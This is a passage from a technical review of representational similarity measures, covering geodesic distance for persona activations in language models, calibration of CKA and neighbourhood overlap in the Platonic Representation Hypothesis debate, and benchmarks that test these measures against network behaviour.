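| UMAP | 64.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% |
| Diffusion map | 65.0% |
| Isomap | 65.8% |
| Geodesic with local rescaling | 68.2% |

Xu and colleagues propose the last measure, which finds shortest routes through a neighbour graph but counts a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which nearby personas rarely differ. Its gain of 6.1 percentage points over Euclidean distance therefore combines two changes. Rescaling alone, as in Mahalanobis distance, added 2.2 points, and following a graph alone, as in Isomap, added 3.7. In a separate test, their method without the rescaling scored 63.8%, or 1.7 points above Euclidean distance, so how much following a graph helps depends on how the distances are calculated.

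Geodesic distance had the largest advantage for pairs whose geodesic distance was greatest relative to their Euclidean distance. In Llama, the advantage rose from 1.4 points in the lowest quarter of pairs to 11.7 in the highest. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because two measures that give almost the same distances can't differ much in accuracy. But Euclidean distance could have been the more accurate measure where the two disagreed. Instead, its score fell from 63.8% in the lowest quarter to 58.9% in the highest, while the geodesic score rose from 65.2% to 70.6%.

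Xu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Measuring behaviour with text embeddings might favour some distances over others, so they repeated the comparison using only the multiple-choice answers. Geodesic distance still did better, with 65.2% against 60.2%. Psychology students also judged 200 triplets without seeing the persona descriptions, and agreed with the automatic labels 86% of the time. Sampling was uneven too, with many ordinary professionals in the pool and fewer unusual characters. Differences in estimated curvature between types of persona remained when they compared personas in equally dense regions, but they didn't test whether geodesic distance keeps its advantage at equal density.

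Even the best measure ranked almost a third of the triplets incorrectly, although Xu and colleagues had chosen triplets with large differences in behaviour. Distances between average activations, however measured, are only a rough guide to how personas behave.

They also steered models from one persona to another. For the most curved pairs in Llama, the consistency of the model's answers at intermediate points was 0.72 along geodesics and 0.58 along straight lines. Human raters gave the geodesic dialogues from such pairs an average of 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, and the straight-line dialogues 3.18. For the flattest pairs, the ratings were almost equal (3.72 and 3.65).

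Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, found a similar dependence on curvature using a different method. They steered along a straight line in the feature space of a polynomial kernel, which becomes a curved path in activation space. On artificial data spread over patches of a sphere, the curved path's advantage over ordinary straight-line steering grew as they shrank the sphere and so increased its curvature. In real models, the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance varied between concepts such as power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, so a straight line may be adequate for one concept and poor for another in the same model.

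## How the choice of measure changes conclusions about models

The experiments on weekdays, ages and personas compared distances within a single model. Researchers also compare many models with each other, and different measures have led them to opposite conclusions about whether vision and language models are coming to represent the world in the same way. Much of the evidence comes from neighbourhood overlap, which uses very little information about distance.

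### Neighbourhood overlap

Neighbourhood overlap is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common, averaged over all inputs. Let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k nearest neighbours of input i in representations A and B. With n inputs,

overlap = (1/n) × the sum over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If the representations are unrelated, the k neighbours of an input in B are in effect a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its neighbours in A is then among them with probability k/(n − 1), which is the chance level. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Unlike the chance level of CKA, it doesn't depend on the number of units.

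The measure depends only on which inputs are among each input's k nearest, so a bend in the manifold has no effect unless it changes those neighbours. The fold in arc B changes them for the two end inputs. With k = 2, input 0 has neighbours 1 and 2 on line A, but 1 and 4 on arc B. Input 4 likewise gains input 0 as a false neighbour and loses input 2. The three middle inputs keep both neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

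With a hundred inputs along the same line and arc, the neighbourhood overlap for k = 10 is exactly 1, because the ten nearest neighbours of an end point on the arc all lie within about 0.40 of it and the other end is 0.764 away. The fold lowers the overlap only when k is at least 20. Linear CKA between the same densely sampled shapes is 0.70, so bending alone can produce perfect neighbourhood overlap and imperfect CKA.

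### The claim that models converge

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. They gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

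Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia, comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. They identified two ways larger models could get higher scores without being more alike, one of which is the upward bias of CKA when layers are wide relative to the number of inputs.

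Searching for the best match can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 layer pairs, and some will score well by luck. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2. The effect is smaller in practice because layers in the same model resemble each other, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score.

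### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how high the score gets when the pictures and captions don't match:

1. Compute the score for every layer pair with the correct captions, and call the highest one T.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of all these highest scores, including T.
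4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

After calibration, a perfect match still scores 1, and unrelated models score 0 at least 95% of the time. Calibration can also reverse the ranking of two pairs of models. A pair of small models with a raw score T = 0.60 and a threshold τ = 0.50 gets a calibrated score of 0.20, while a pair of larger models with T = 0.70 and τ = 0.65 gets 0.14.

The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration.

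| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes result comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs because calibrating that measure is slow. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Calibration weakened the trend, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbourhood overlap, which is evidence that the models have something in common.

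### Objections to calibrating the best layer pair

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. For two layers with effective dimensionalities γ₁ and γ₂, the average linear CKA after shuffling is

√(γ₁γ₂) / (n − 1).

Chance scores are highest for the layers with the highest dimensionality, which aren't necessarily the layers that match best. Suppose the best-matching layers have a CKA of 0.40 and a chance threshold of 0.05, while two other layers reach 0.30 by chance. Calibrating the best-matching layers alone gives 0.37, but calibrating the maximum over all layers gives only 0.14, because it uses the other two layers' chance score of 0.30 as the threshold.

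Neighbourhood overlap has the same chance level in every layer, so this problem largely doesn't affect it. Its stability under calibration is therefore partly a property of the measure, not just evidence about the models.

Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between model size and CKA within each family of language models. Calibrating the maximum CKA changed this correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. For Pythia it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, because raw CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. When they instead chose a layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families.

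This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating every layer pair separately before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, a reversal Shi and colleagues had not predicted. The results for debiased CKA are also hard to reconcile, because its trend changed by at most 0.06 within families but vanished when Gröger and colleagues pooled all the models.

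Neighbourhood overlap also has a weakness, because its results can depend on how extreme activations are handled. Huh and colleagues limited these activations before scaling every vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues didn't limit them, the trend for BLOOMZ at mid-depth reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbourhood overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA.

### Coarse and fine neighbourhoods

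When two models are compared by the overlap between their k nearest neighbours, the result can depend on how many inputs the neighbours are drawn from. With k at 10 and 1,024 inputs, the neighbours are the nearest 1%, and may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) added more pictures and captions while keeping k at 10. Overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. Overlap for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. When k grew with the pool, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable.

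The trend with capability also disappeared with a million inputs and k = 10, but returned when k covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance in such a large pool, but identical representations would agree at every scale.

They also tested 55 language models, many of them newer than those in the original study. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't continue the earlier trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than their average would have. On two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

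Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale, since for a fixed k, the k nearest neighbors cover shorter distances as the pool grows. This explains why the two sets of numbers differ, but it doesn't contradict the claim that fine-grained agreement is poor.

### Which inputs are near, and how near

Gröger and colleagues also concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They based this on CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel (σ = 0.1). Raw scores were near 1, but they were about as high when the captions were shuffled, so calibrated scores were near 0.

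A kernel this narrow can hardly detect agreement. Koepke and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.80 between a picture's vector in DINOv2 and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 0.63, and the kernel gives a pair that far apart a similarity of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. It therefore treats almost every input as similar only to itself, as in the earlier example of the line and the shuffled line.

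You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, provide a better test. They divide all the distances in each model by a typical large distance, and then weight each shared neighbour by

exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its distances in the two models and τ here sets how much mismatch is acceptable. Calibrated overlap kept 86% of its unweighted value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01. The increase with model capability also flattened as τ fell.

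These percentages are close to what we would expect if the logarithms of the distances differed by 0.16 on average, with small differences more common than large ones. The models' distances to a shared neighbour would then typically be within about 17% of each other, whereas τ = 0.01 requires agreement to about 1%. So the models agree roughly on how near shared neighbours are. That agreement is less impressive if the distances vary little to begin with, as they often do in high-dimensional spaces.

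You and colleagues also dispute the claim that the agreement is only local. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the least total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. This count also rose with model capability after calibration. In the five-input example, the tree for arc B includes the false link between the ends, so it shares three of its four links with the tree for line A.

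A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If it didn't, adding that link and removing a longer one from the resulting loop would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so counting shared links mostly repeats neighbourhood overlap with k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, which is some evidence that the models also agree at a larger scale. Because these matches showed no established trend with model size, there is little evidence that this agreement is growing.

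### Whether curvature explains the pattern

None of these studies measured geodesic distance between distant inputs. Bending the same manifold in different ways can produce high neighbourhood overlap with lower CKA, as the densely sampled line and arc show, but the results don't support this as the main explanation for the pattern in vision and language models.

If two representations differed only by bending, overlap at a fixed k should rise towards 1 as inputs become denser, because straight lines between neighbours follow the manifold more closely. Between vision and language models, overlap fell instead. Shi and colleagues conjecture that overlap approaches 0 when one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. This is likely with captions, because two photographs of a car from different angles can have nearly the same caption, and a vision model can still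 tell them apart. Longer captions increased agreement in Koepke and colleagues' tests, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether a single increasing function could convert one model's distances into the other's. Gentle, uniform bending would make this possible, because the straight-line distance between two points grows with the distance along the curve, but more and more slowly. After a linear fit, the best increasing function explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch. This is evidence against uniform bending, but not against folds or bends that affect only some inputs.

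You and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they repeated their analysis with distances based on the covariance of nearby activation vectors instead of Euclidean distance. Agreement again weakened as they required closer matches, and only 3% remained at τ = 0.01. But they kept the neighbours and tree links they had selected using Euclidean distance, so their result concerns local stretching, and they could have missed a fold that brings distant parts of a manifold together.

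Geodesic distances would be hard to estimate from these data. In OpenLLaMA, the average cosine between a caption and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 captions is 0.50. If the vectors have length 1, the two are about 1.0 apart, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles. Methods such as Isomap need the links between neighbours to be short compared with the bends in the manifold, and these links are probably too long.

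### Testing measures against what networks do

When measures disagree about models, it helps to know which to trust. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They collected representations that differed in properties such as layer or random seed, and used the most accurate one as a reference. They checked whether representations farther from the reference under a given measure also differed more from it in accuracy.

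In one test, directions were deleted from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. A change counted as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Linear CKA did not reach its threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a linear classifier's accuracy at judging sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. The Procrustes distance reached its threshold when about 85% of the directions were gone, and a weighted form of CCA at about 55%.

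The weighted CCA had the opposite fault. It placed the seventh layers of two differently seeded networks farther apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. The rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy were:

| What varied, and the accuracy used | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer; linear classifier for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
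| Seed and deleted directions; linear classifier for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed; unfamiliar sentence types | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes never performed much worse than the best measure, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. All the measures failed the last test, so a small distance between two networks doesn't guarantee that they will behave alike on unusual inputs.

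*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or output. The other four use networks that ought to differ because of how the researchers trained or selected them. Some, for instance, learned from correct labels and others from random ones, and some could rely on an added feature that revealed the answer.

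No measure did best in all three domains. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined, did best for vision. It is closely related to neighbourhood overlap. If two sets of k neighbours have a fraction o in common, their Jaccard similarity is o/(2 − o).

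Results for one language model (BERT) and one vision model (ResNet18) show how much the tests disagree. The first, second and last rows are rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores separate the groups of networks, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Test | CKA, BERT | Jaccard, BERT | CKA, ResNet18 | Jaccard, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
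| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Correct or random labels | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on an added feature | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amount of data augmentation | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

### Why behaviour is an incomplete standard

Two networks that are both 90% accurate could make their mistakes on entirely different pictures and so disagree on a fifth of all pictures, which comparing their accuracy would not show. Comparing individual outputs would reveal the disagreement, but outputs depend only on the information that the rest of the network uses. Theiss and colleagues' networks computed exactly the same function, yet their similarity tables were nearly uncorrelated. A test based on outputs would therefore penalise any measure that correctly detected this difference.

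The result also depends on how the researcher reads out the information. Line A and arc B are equivalent for decoders that can use the angle, but not for linear readouts. Several of Ding and colleagues' tests rely on linear classifiers, which favours measures that reflect straight-line arrangement. Neither benchmark includes RSA or CKA with geodesic distances, so we can't judge from these results whether the geodesic versions would do better.

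Training networks to rely on a known feature comes closer to testing what they encode. In that test, CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly. Dujmović and colleagues found instead that a network relying on a single pixel can closely resemble a normal one. The results differ because of the test pictures. Klabunde and colleagues added the giveaway feature at random, so networks that used it arranged the pictures differently from networks that didn't, whereas Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that both arrangements would match. Klabunde and colleagues caution that even in the benchmark's tests, researchers can't fully control what a network learns, and two networks that behave identically may still work differently inside.

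### Scores that change with the dataset

The choice of inputs changed the RSA score between the line and the arc, and it also changes the scores between real models. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another to test whether models that are relatively similar on one are also relatively similar on the other.

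How well similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another depended mostly on how the models had learned. Similarities carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less well among models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and model size mattered much less. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity were fairly stable across datasets, while those in the middle varied most. RSA and CKA with a narrower kernel gave similar results, so changing the measure doesn't remove the dependence on the data.

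Neighbourhood overlap also depends on how the data pair pictures with text. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each picture and another with 12 generated pictures for each prompt. Overlap fell as they added captions or pictures, even when they counted any caption of the right picture as a match. The original 1,024 pairs had one caption per picture, which favours high overlap.

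Ciernik and colleagues also found that models with more similar representations tended to have more similar accuracy on datasets covering a single domain. This link varied widely in strength on datasets covering several domains and was consistently weak on specialised datasets, such as medical images.
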